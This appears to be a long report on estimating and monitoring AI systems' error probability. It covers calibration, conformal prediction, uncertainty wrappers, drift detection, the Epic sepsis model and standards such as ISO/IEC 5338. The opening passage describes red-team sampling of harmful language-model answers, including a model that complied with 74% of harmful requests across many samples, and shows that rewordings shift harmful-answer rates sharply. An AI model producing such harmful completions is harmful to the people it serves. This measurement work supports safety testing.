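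Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to measure whole answers. They draw answers from a version of the model altered to give harmful ones more often, and reweight each by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. However, some of the published estimates are below one in a billion, which is too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically shift the sampling effort towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event, without using an altered model. They report better efficiency and reliability than with direct sampling.

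Angell and colleagues also show that testers learn little from one answer per query. When one model gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Rewording a request without any intent to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about one in 10 million to 28%. An estimate that is accurate for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another wording of the same request.

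## Confidence scores for single outputs

Suppose a detector misses 2% of people overall. It misses 20% in heavy rain, where one encounter in 20 occurs, and about 1% in the other encounters. A car whose software always assumes a 2% error probability will drive too cautiously in dry weather and not cautiously enough in heavy rain. To decide whether to slow down, the software needs an estimate of the error probability for the detector's current output.

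Since a deterministic model is either right or wrong about a given input, the probability that one output is wrong must refer to a group of inputs that resemble the current one. Every input belongs to many such groups. A pedestrian detector might miss the person in 2% of all encounters, 20% of those in heavy rain, and 60% of those in heavy rain where the person wears a dark coat. The narrowest group is the most informative, but testers have the fewest examples of it.

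*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count for each situation, such as rain, low wind and daylight. With the usual settings, it estimates the miss probability after k misses in n encounters as (k + 1)/(n + 2), which equals the posterior mean under a uniform prior, and reports an uncertainty of 2/(n + 2). Four misses in 20 rainy encounters give an estimate of 23% with an uncertainty of 9%, while after 2,000 dry encounters the uncertainty is 0.1%. If the system assigns a 70% probability to its being rainy, a miss adds 0.7 to the count for rain and 0.3 to the count for dry weather.

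Many models also attach a confidence score to each output, a numerical estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The relevant group is then all outputs with the same score.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its confidence scores agree with the share of outputs that turn out right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

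P(output is right | score = c) = c, for every c from 0 to 1.

Of 100 outputs with a score of 0.8, about 80 should be right. To check this, testers sort outputs into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. The invented results below are for a traffic sign classifier that gave only three different scores.

| Score | Outputs | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
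| 0.99 | 600 | 588 | 98% | 1 point |
| 0.95 | 300 | 264 | 88% | 7 points |
| 0.70 | 100 | 48 | 48% | 22 points |

The classifier is overconfident in every bin. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average score_b|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b and n is the total. For the table, the ECE is 0.6 × 1% + 0.3 × 7% + 0.1 × 22%, or 4.9%.

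Another measure, the Brier score, does not need bins. It is the average squared difference between each score cᵢ and the result rᵢ, which is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ)²

Lower is better, and the classifier in the table has a Brier score of 0.075.

The classifier is right 90% of the time overall. If it attached a score of 0.90 to every output, its ECE on these results would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to pick out the 100 outputs that are wrong about half the time. The Brier score exposes this, because it would rise to 0.090. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, use a standard decomposition that shows why:

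Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance depends only on the error rate, and is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 here. Resolution measures how much the accuracy in each bin differs from the overall accuracy, and unreliability is the average squared gap between score and accuracy. For the table, the sum is 0.090 − 0.022 + 0.006, or about 0.075. A constant score has no unreliability, but it has no resolution either. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a calibration method for language models and reports that it avoids this problem, improving calibration "without collapsing confidence into an uninformative average".

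ECE also depends on where testers draw the bins. Suppose half the outputs have a score of 0.6 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a score of 0.8 and are right 60% of the time. The less accurate outputs have the higher score, but if all the outputs fall into one bin, its average score is 0.7 and its accuracy is 70%, so the ECE is zero. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, describe the need for bins as a major limitation of ECE that also makes it unreliable for small test sets.

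A system with a low ECE can still make many errors, including dangerous ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Of the models it ranked, the one with the lowest ECE also missed the largest share of harmful items. Another model had an ECE of 3% on harmful items but 73% on the harmless ones it wrongly flagged. Part of that gap would appear even with perfect calibration. If a moderator flags 100 posts with a score of 0.9 and 90 are harmful, its scores are calibrated, but it is wrong about all ten harmless posts despite scoring them at 0.9.

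These measures all rely on labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the usual methods for correcting scores assume each input has one right label. If six of ten radiologists see pneumonia in an X-ray and the label records only the majority view, those methods favor a score close to 1, although 0.6 would better reflect the experts' opinion. The study therefore adjusts scores to match the spread of annotators' answers.

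### Where the scores come from

A neural network that classifies images computes a number zₖ for each possible answer k, called a logit. Its output layer usually converts the logits into positive values that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

scoreₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all answers j

If the logits are 5 for "person" and 2 for "no person", the softmax score for "person" is 0.95. The softmax formula does not guarantee that the network is right 95% of the time when it gives that score.

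Developers can also train several networks from different random starting points and average their scores. If three networks in such an ensemble give "person" scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.73, so the disagreement lowers the confidence. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each parameter instead of a single value. Its score is an average over the parameter values that are plausible given the training data, which takes a lot of computation. Dropout approximates this average with less computation by running one network repeatedly with different parts switched off at random and averaging the results.

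Temperature scaling corrects the scores of a trained network by dividing every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. A T above 1 lowers the score of the chosen answer, and a T below 1 raises it. With T = 2, the logits 5 and 2 become 2.5 and 1, and the score for "person" falls from 0.95 to 0.82. Developers choose the T that makes the right answers in a set of held-out examples most probable. The correction is meant to make outputs with a score of 0.8 right about 80% of the time. It does not change the accuracy, because the same answer still has the highest logit. For a yes-or-no classifier, it also keeps the outputs in the same order of confidence, so the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones no better than before.

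### From overconfidence to underconfidence

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Guo and colleagues found the opposite for the much larger networks of 2017. One network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error of 16.5% on a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3%. They attribute the poor calibration to the loss function used in training. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the network kept becoming more confident well after its confidence scores had stopped improving on new pictures, while the error rate still fell from 29% to 27%.

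This result describes the networks of its time, though people still repeat it as a general fact about neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some newer designs, such as vision transformers, were much better calibrated without correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that more recent image classifiers were underconfident on ordinary photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 9.4% because its scores were too low. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6%.

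Hekler and colleagues also corrupted the photographs with effects such as fog and blur. This lowered accuracy more than confidence, so the underconfident networks became better calibrated as the pictures got worse. A correction fitted to clean photographs could then make calibration worse. For a network called EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 3.4 percentage points at the most severe corruption. On corrupted pictures of skin lesions, however, calibration got worse as errors increased, as in the older studies. Hekler and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' prior training, which included vast numbers of ordinary photographs but few medical images.

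Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on inputs with realistic changes, such as images from a different hospital scanner. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, the most effective remedy was adding a few task-unrelated images to the set used to correct the scores. Methods that improved calibration on changed inputs often worsened it on familiar ones. A developer cannot assume from the type of network that its scores are too high or too low, so they have to measure calibration on inputs like those the system will receive.

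### Conformal prediction

Instead of attaching a score to one answer, conformal prediction outputs a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a sign classifier, the procedure has four steps:

1. Developers take n labelled images that played no part in training, for example 19.
2. For each image, they subtract the model's score for the right answer from 1. The result is large when the model gave the right answer a low score.
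3. They sort the results from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 19 images this is the 18th. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For each new image, the system outputs every sign with a score of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

If the model gives a new image a score of 0.96 for a stop sign, the set contains only the stop sign. For a blurred image, it might give 0.48 to a speed limit of 30, 0.41 to a limit of 80 and 0.11 to a limit of 50. The set then contains 30 and 80, and the car can safely obey the lower limit.

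The procedure works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 19 others, its result from step 2 is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth among all 20 results. The chance that it ranks in the first 18 is 18/20, or 90%, and in those cases the set contains the right sign. The scores do not need to be calibrated, and the model does not even need to be good. With a poor model, the sets still contain the right answer 90% of the time, but they are too large to be of much use.

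The guaranteed 90%, known as coverage, is an average over new inputs and over possible calibration sets. With only 19 calibration images, the finished system's true coverage has about an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 999, it will almost always be between 87% and 93%.

Coverage can also differ between groups of inputs. If one image in 20 shows heavy rain, the sets could contain the right sign in only 60% of rainy images and 91.6% of the others, and the average would still be 90%. The guarantee applies to this average, not separately to rainy images or to sets with a single answer, which a system is most likely to act on. It also no longer holds if the inputs drift away from the calibration data.

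A strict target requires many calibration examples. To limit misses to one in 5,000, as in Pai's requirement for the sign-detection system, developers need at least 4,999. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, so the set must include every possible answer to meet the target.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) applies a conformal method to a prediction about a whole system. A neural network steers a racing car from camera images, and a separate predictor uses the most recent images to estimate the probability that the car will stay on the track for a given number of future frames. This probability is closer to what safety engineers need than a score for one classification, because the car can stay on the track despite some erroneous outputs.

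Mao and colleagues compare two ways to predict the probability that a system will be safe. Some predictors estimate it directly, while others first forecast the coming images and then judge whether they show a safe state. In tests with a simulated racing car, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and small physical racing cars, the forecasting approach did better over long periods. Predicting a calibrated probability was also easier than predicting a "safe" or "unsafe" label. Conformal calibration converts the raw scores into probabilities with statistical bounds.

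Forecast images become less realistic the further ahead they reach, so the predictor that judges them sees images unlike its training data. Mao and colleagues adapted the predictor to these images without labels, which kept accuracy high and substantially reduced false positives. However, a conformal bound computed before the adaptation does not automatically apply afterwards, so engineers would have to check the adapted predictor against real outcomes.

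### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is a component outside the model that estimates the chance of an error from the conditions in which the model is used. In the traffic sign example that Groß and colleagues describe, these conditions include rain, darkness and dirt on the lens. A decision tree groups conditions in which the model has similar error rates. A separate component checks whether the system is within its intended scope, for example by using GPS to detect that a car built for German signs has left Germany.

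Developers then count the model's errors in each group on representative data not used to build the tree. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) explain in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* that a dependable estimate is an upper limit on the chance of error at a stated confidence level. If the model made no errors on 3,000 images taken in clear daylight, the 95% upper limit is 0.1%. If it also made none on 30 images taken in heavy rain at night, the limit for that group is 9.5%. The wrapper's estimate is thus more cautious for groups with little test data, whereas a softmax score does not reflect how many similar images developers have tested.

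Engineers can also read the tree and check whether its groups make sense. But every image in a group gets the same estimate, so if the recorded conditions don't include clothing, a person in a dark coat gets the same estimate as one in a yellow jacket.

Groß and colleagues extended the wrapper to successive images of the same sign. If the estimated chances of error for three images are 20%, 10% and 5%, multiplying them gives 0.1%, but this is correct only if the errors are independent, which is no more likely here than in the earlier examples of voting. Taking the lowest, 5%, tends to pick an estimate that is too low, and taking the highest loses the benefit of having three images. Their wrapper instead learns from data how the chance of error depends on features of the series, such as its length and the share of outputs that agree. They tested it on 1,307 series of German traffic signs,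 to which they added simulated rain, dirt and other defects based partly on weather records. Combining the outputs improved accuracy, and using the features of the series improved the uncertainty estimates.

### Declining to answer

With selective prediction, a system answers only when its score reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. Coverage here means the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the classifier in the earlier table, raising the threshold has the following effect:

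| Lowest score accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 100 of 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 48 of 900 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 60% | 12 of 600 | 2% |

Each reduction in risk leaves more cases unanswered. If the classifier gave every output a score of 0.90, it could only answer all cases or none. A supplier can advertise the 2% error rate without mentioning that the system leaves 40% of inputs to somebody else, so the two figures should be reported together. The error figures from the IDx-DR trial likewise excluded people for whom the system gave no result.

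Whether abstention makes the whole process safer depends on who or what takes over. If a system makes 100 errors, 52 of them in its 100 lowest-scoring cases, and a person who handles those cases instead gets 20 wrong, the total falls to 68. A self-driving car cannot wait for a person to decide whether to brake, so it needs a fallback such as slowing down. *Dirichlet uncertainty wrappers for actionable algorithm accuracy accountability and auditability* (2019) shows that an operator can add abstention to a yes-or-no classifier without access to its internals, by computing an uncertainty score for each decision and withholding the least certain ones.

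Any threshold that rejects the 12 errors with a score of 0.99 also rejects the 588 correct answers with the same score. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 warns that classifiers "often fail silently by providing incorrect but confident outputs". This can happen when an input is far from the training data, or when a familiar input is changed slightly, for example by an attacker. According to TR 5469, the strength of a network's output is useful only after it has been carefully calibrated to a probability. It also describes monitors that do not depend on the score. Some compare the input with the training data, and others check the output against known limits and switch to a simpler backup function if it exceeds them.

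### The planned international standard

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification on these methods, TS 25223. According to the proposal, which BSI published for comment as *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, existing standards, including TR 5469, do not consider the subject in detail. The specification is meant to define terms, describe methods and their uses, and set requirements for every stage of the life cycle. The Serbian standards institute ISS lists it under the same title as a new project registered on 6 August 2024, an early stage at which no draft is open to public comment. The German institute DIN lists the joint ISO and IEC working group on functional safety and AI as the responsible committee.

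Until TS 25223 appears, the closest document is DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as DIN SPEC 92005. Its structure is very similar to the one proposed for the TS. It has clauses on calibration, overconfidence and statistical confidence, and a traffic sign example with an uncertainty wrapper. Michael Kläs, who helped develop uncertainty wrappers, was deputy chairman of the group that wrote the DIN document, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*.

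## How the error probability changes after deployment

A test measures the error probability of one model on one mix of inputs, and both can change once the system is in use. Clause 6.3.7 of ISO/IEC 5338 lists changes in the environment and autonomous changes as two causes. A change in the environment can alter how often each kind of input arrives, or what the right output is. In an autonomous change, the model starts to give different outputs, for example because it keeps learning from the data it receives in use.

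### Data drift and concept drift

Data drift is a change in the inputs. The commuter service described earlier had a miss probability of 0.85% when 10% of its frames with people were taken at night. If that share rises to 40% in winter, the miss probability rises to 1.9%, even though the detector is unchanged. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 gives the less obvious example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. The readings can shift even if the scene stays the same.

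Concept drift is a change in the right output for a given input. TR 5469 describes a model that uses distance measurements to determine how close an operator may stand to a machine. Suppose 1.5 metres was enough when developers trained the model, but the factory now runs the machine faster and the safe distance is 2 metres. The model still classifies an operator at 1.7 metres as safe, which was correct before the change but is now an error.

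TR 5469 defines concept drift as a change in the relationship between the inputs and the model's output, accompanied by a change in the distribution of the inputs. The definition does not fit the report's own example, in which only the required output changes. The inputs stay the same, and an unchanged model gives the same outputs as before. ISO/IEC 5338 refers to the desired output instead of the model's output, which fits the example better.

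### Continuous validation

Clause 6.4.14 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 5338 describes how to monitor a model in use. The project team checks for data drift by comparing the model's inputs with its training data. It checks for concept drift by measuring performance on updated test data or looking for anomalies in the outputs, for example by comparing recent outputs with earlier ones. The team also monitors other requirements that may change, such as execution time and fairness. It decides how often to repeat the checks and logs the results. Guard rails can restrict outputs to a permitted range or switch to a safe alternative model if something deviates.

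If deviations are "substantial", the model requires retraining or continuous learning. The clause gives no figure for "substantial", so an organisation has to derive a threshold from its own limit on errors. According to the clause, a deviation can also indicate poor data or a malfunction. Retraining would then be the wrong response, because a model retrained on readings from a broken sensor would learn to fit the faulty readings.

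Systems that learn continuously without human involvement should also return automatically to an earlier model when defined thresholds are reached. For other systems, clause 6.3.5 only permits this rollback, as a quick remedy for poor performance. Rollback works well against a harmful autonomous change, since the earlier model does not contain it, but does little when the environment has changed. For example, last year's detector would miss just as many people on winter nights.

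According to Clause 6.3.5, installed copies of one system can also behave differently from each other. If each copy learns from its own surroundings, each has its own error probability, so testing one copy provides little information about the others.

### Control charts

Suppose the operator of a set of number-plate cameras knows that they misread 2% of plates. Each week a clerk checks 1,000 randomly chosen readings against the photographs. Even if nothing changes, the number of errors will vary around 20. A control chart plots the weekly error rate and raises an alarm when it crosses limits that chance alone rarely exceeds:

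limits = p₀ ± 3 · √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]

Here p₀ is the usual error rate and n is the number of readings checked. The square root is 0.44%, so the upper limit is 3.3%, and 34 or more errors in a week trigger an alarm. (A rate below the lower limit of 0.7% is also worth investigating, as the clerk may have become careless.)

| True error probability | Chance of 34 or more errors in a week | Average wait for an alarm |
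|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 0.24% | 8 years |
| 3% | 25% | 4 weeks |
| 4% | 85% | just over a week |

If the clerk checked only 100 readings a week, the upper limit would be 6.2%, and the chart would take more than nine weeks on average to show that the error probability had doubled to 4%.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small lasting changes sooner than a limit on single weekly counts, because it adds up the excess errors from week to week. Suppose the operator subtracts 25 from each week's error count, adds the result to a running total that never falls below zero, and sets an alarm for when the total exceeds 20. Weekly counts of 27, 31, 29, 33 and 30 give totals of 2, 8, 12, 20 and 25, so the alarm goes off in the fifth week. An alarm set at 34 errors in a single week would not have gone off.

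Both charts assume independent errors, so false alarms become more frequent if errors cluster, for example because fog lasts for days.

### Monitoring without correct answers

When nobody has time to check outputs, engineers can compare recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones. In one method, they measure the distance between a group of 200 earlier images and a group of 200 recent ones. They then measure it 999 more times, each time splitting all 400 images into two random groups. If the original distance is greater than nearly all the others, the inputs have probably changed.

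A change in inputs does not always increase the error probability. If the commuter service drove only by day, its inputs would change and its miss probability would fall to 0.5%. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group before and after COVID-19 arrived. A comparison of images and outputs detected the change, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it, hardly changed. However, an average over many conditions can hide a decline in one of them, and results for individual conditions were more sensitive to drift in these experiments.

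Detection also takes a lot of data. When Kore and colleagues artificially increased the share of male patients, they detected an increase of 40% with samples of 4,000 images, but never detected any increase with samples of 500. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor can raise an alarm when a system's errors have not changed. The study used two X-ray classifiers that compute their outputs from 1,024 internal numbers. Some changes to those numbers cancel out before they affect any output. The researchers made six such changes, and a monitor of the internal numbers raised an alarm every time, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

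The researchers also altered the images themselves, for example with blur and noise. The shift in the average output score best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, while signals from the internal numbers did no better than assuming the average harm in every case. But an internal signal best predicted a loss of AUROC, so the choice of monitor depends on which kind of deterioration matters. Neither classifier had reached the accuracy target set beforehand, so the study is better evidence about monitors than about clinical performance.

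The error probability can also rise without any visible change in the model's inputs or outputs. In the example of the faster machine, the operator stands at the same distances as before and the model gives the same outputs, so comparing either with past data does not reveal the increase. To detect it, someone has to supply new correct answers, in this case the new safe distance.

### Delayed and missing outcomes

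After deployment, the correct answers needed to check a system's outputs often arrive late. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a model that predicted patients' deterioration, and two to eight weeks for a diagnostic tool. A control chart of the diagnostic tool's errors could therefore be two months out of date.

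The deterioration model's AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 afterwards. Its calibration slope fell sooner, from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme and exaggerate the differences in risk between patients. In the first six months, the model still ranked patients almost as well as before, but its risk estimates had become unreliable. A radiology model's AUROC fell more, from 0.86 to 0.79, while its slope fell only to 0.89.

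Kopanitsa also found that calibration tended to be worse when more inputs, such as laboratory results, were missing or late. Staff can see these gaps immediately, so the gaps are a useful early warning, although the study does not establish that they caused the decline.

Acting on an output can prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. A bank that refuses a loan cannot find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. If an AI system reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody looks for the abnormalities it missed. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists could report a random selection of these X-rays. If they found no missed abnormalities in 3,000 of them, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of "normal" reports that are wrong would be 0.1%, by the rule of three.

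Successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 60 of whom would develop a dangerous condition without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of those cases. In the records, only 30% of the alerts then appear correct, although the true figure is 60%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports simulations in which this effect made the apparent share of correct alerts about 65% lower than the true share when alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points.

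Hospitals could withhold alerts for randomly chosen patients and measure the errors there, but those patients might suffer for it. Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead:

true share of correct alerts = observed share − C / P(A)

P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, and C is the change the model causes in the probability of the condition. In the example, C is −0.03 and P(A) is 0.1, so the corrected share is 0.30 + 0.30, or 60%. C is difficult to find because it requires an estimate of how well the treatment works, and that estimate is biased if treated and untreated patients differ in ways nobody recorded.

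The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for deciding on treatment. If acting on the scores had changed patients' outcomes, the scores would no longer match those outcomes.

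### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, sells a model that predicts it, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. They covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, with a new score every 15 minutes. At an alert threshold of 6, the published counts imply these results:

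| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the stays with an alert involved no sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Its AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

This gap reflects more than drift. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed the model on data from three health systems from 2013 to 2015, so both the hospital and the period were different. The test oracle differed too. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said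 that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that mattered less to hospitals and patients.

The arrival of COVID-19 changed the model's inputs abruptly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the additional alerts may have been correct.

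Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it to their own past data, and according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Epic trained it using a clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

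The improvement is clear, but the results still varied greatly between sites. To find 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, so a threshold copied from another site could produce far too many alerts or far too few. Even with the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis.

The 60% also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed reduces the share detected there to 42%. Wong and colleagues add that the alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. An alert could therefore have counted as correct partly because it prompted those orders.

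In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version. Such organisations could monitor how their own copy performs, but *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes AI monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

### Hosted language models

When a company uses a language model over the internet, the error probability can also change because the provider replaces the model or alters the instructions and filters around it. The company's software and its users' questions stay the same, so to the company, the system seems to have changed by itself. Monitoring the inputs will not reveal the change, and the company cannot go back to the old version once the provider has withdrawn it.

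The company can keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and run it on each new version. Suppose the old version gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 75 wrong, correcting 15 of the old errors and making 40 new ones. The comparison then depends on the 55 questions that only one version got wrong. If the two versions were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.1%. Because many language models' answers vary at random, the company should also run the old version twice to see how many answers change without any update.

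An unchanged error rate can also hide a problem. If the new version corrects 30 errors and makes 30 others, its error rate on the test is still 5%. But the company may have designed its checks to catch the old errors, and those checks may not catch the new ones.

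## Where measurement is required and where it is advised

A company that runs the same test questions on each new version of a language model usually does so by choice. Other organisations must measure errors under a law, a contract or a standard they claim to follow. These obligations vary greatly in strength. Clause 6.3.7 of ISO/IEC 5338 is among the weakest, while a US rule for eye-screening software requires confidence intervals.

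### What "shall be considered" requires

In international standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. Clause 6.3.7 says "shall be considered", so an organisation with a safety-related system has to examine whether it needs processes for measuring quantities such as error probability, but it can decide that it does not. If it does measure, no result breaches the clause, even if a detector is found to miss half of all people.

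An organisation must still measure something to conform, because the general measurement process applies in full to every AI system. If a manager needs an error rate for a decision, that process already leads to one. The additional sentence matters for safety-related systems when no manager has asked for an error rate, because somebody then has to raise the subject.

For other systems, the clause recommends the measurement processes themselves. Read literally, this recommendation goes further than the requirement, which is only to consider measuring. The intent was presumably to demand more of safety-related systems. An organisation can ignore the recommendation and still conform, but it cannot skip the consideration required for safety-related systems.

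Clause 5.4.3 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines conformance as implementing all the processes, activities and tasks in the standard. If one of them is not relevant to a system, the organisation must justify and document the omission. The clause does not mention cost or lack of time as reasons for an omission.

An organisation that has considered measuring error probability and decided against it is safer justifying that decision in writing, because an auditor cannot check a discussion that left no record. Whether this rule requires a written justification is debatable. A lenient reading requires only that the organisation consider measurement, which it has done, while a strict reading treats the measurement process as missing and in need of justification.

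Clause 5.4.3 also applies the conformance rules of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288. Under those rules, a claim of full conformance lists the processes it covers, and tailored conformance allows parts of the standard to be modified or omitted. A buyer reading a conformance claim should therefore ask whether it covers measurement.

The rule on audit trails in clause 6.3.4 has the same two levels but requires more. For a safety-related system, the organisation "shall have" a trail that includes the origin of the data, the risk analysis and the decisions taken. For other systems the trail "can be recommended", which is weaker than the recommendation to measure. The next sentence requires development of "an AI system" to include an audit strategy, and does not limit this to safety-related systems. The developer of a film recommender therefore seems to need an audit strategy, although the audit trail is optional.

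For a safety-related system, a decision not to measure error probability belongs in the audit trail. The audit clause also suggests documenting why developers preferred one model over others, which is hard to explain without comparing the models' errors. The audit requirement may therefore lead to more measurement than clause 6.3.7 does.

These provisions bind only organisations that claim conformity with ISO/IEC 5338 or must follow it under a contract or law. A buyer who wants a particular error probability has to put it in the contract. Clause 6.4.2 calls it "crucial" to obtain explicit agreement on requirements, including critical performance measures.

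The contract also has to specify what counts as proof. In the earlier example of wind turbine blades, the system marked 384 of 400 known defects, a coverage of 96%. This result meets a requirement of 95% coverage in the test, but not a requirement for evidence that the true coverage is at least 95%, because the 95% confidence interval extends below that level, from about 93.6% to 97.7%.

### What makes a system safety-related

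In functional safety, a system is safety-related if it carries out a function needed for a safe state. IEC 61508 ties each such safety function to certain equipment and a specific hazardous event. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 classifies AI by its connection with the safety function. The examples below are invented and concern a factory robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
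|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions | A camera system that stops the robot when a person comes near |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make automated decisions | A diagnostic model that reports a dirty sensor |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can make automated decisions | A model that writes code for the stop function |
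| B2 | Helps only in development, with no automated decisions | A model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A planner that moves the robot closer to people, so that it has to stop more often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A program on another computer that counts finished parts |

The level helps determine what developers have to show. At level D, they can use existing risk-reduction concepts with any AI technology, and the model can keep learning in use. At the other levels, the model has to stop learning before the system goes into use, and a deep learning model is likely to need additional methods, which may not exist yet. This gives developers a reason to leave the safety function to conventional equipment and keep the AI separate.

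*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) takes this approach. The AI predicts how hydrogen will spread, to make operators more aware of their situation, while an independent conventional system performs the emergency shutdown. The designers assign the AI to level D. The separation protects the shutdown from wrong predictions, but an operator may still walk into the gas if the AI underestimates how far it has spread. Level C also seems possible, because operators who act on the predictions can change how often the shutdown has to intervene.

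The definition is easy to apply to a vision system that triggers a robot's emergency stop. The robot is the equipment, contact with a person is the hazardous event, and standstill is the safe state. The AI is at level A1, so a missed person is an error in the safety function itself. The AI's error probability, measured per encounter, contributes directly to the function's probability of failure on demand.

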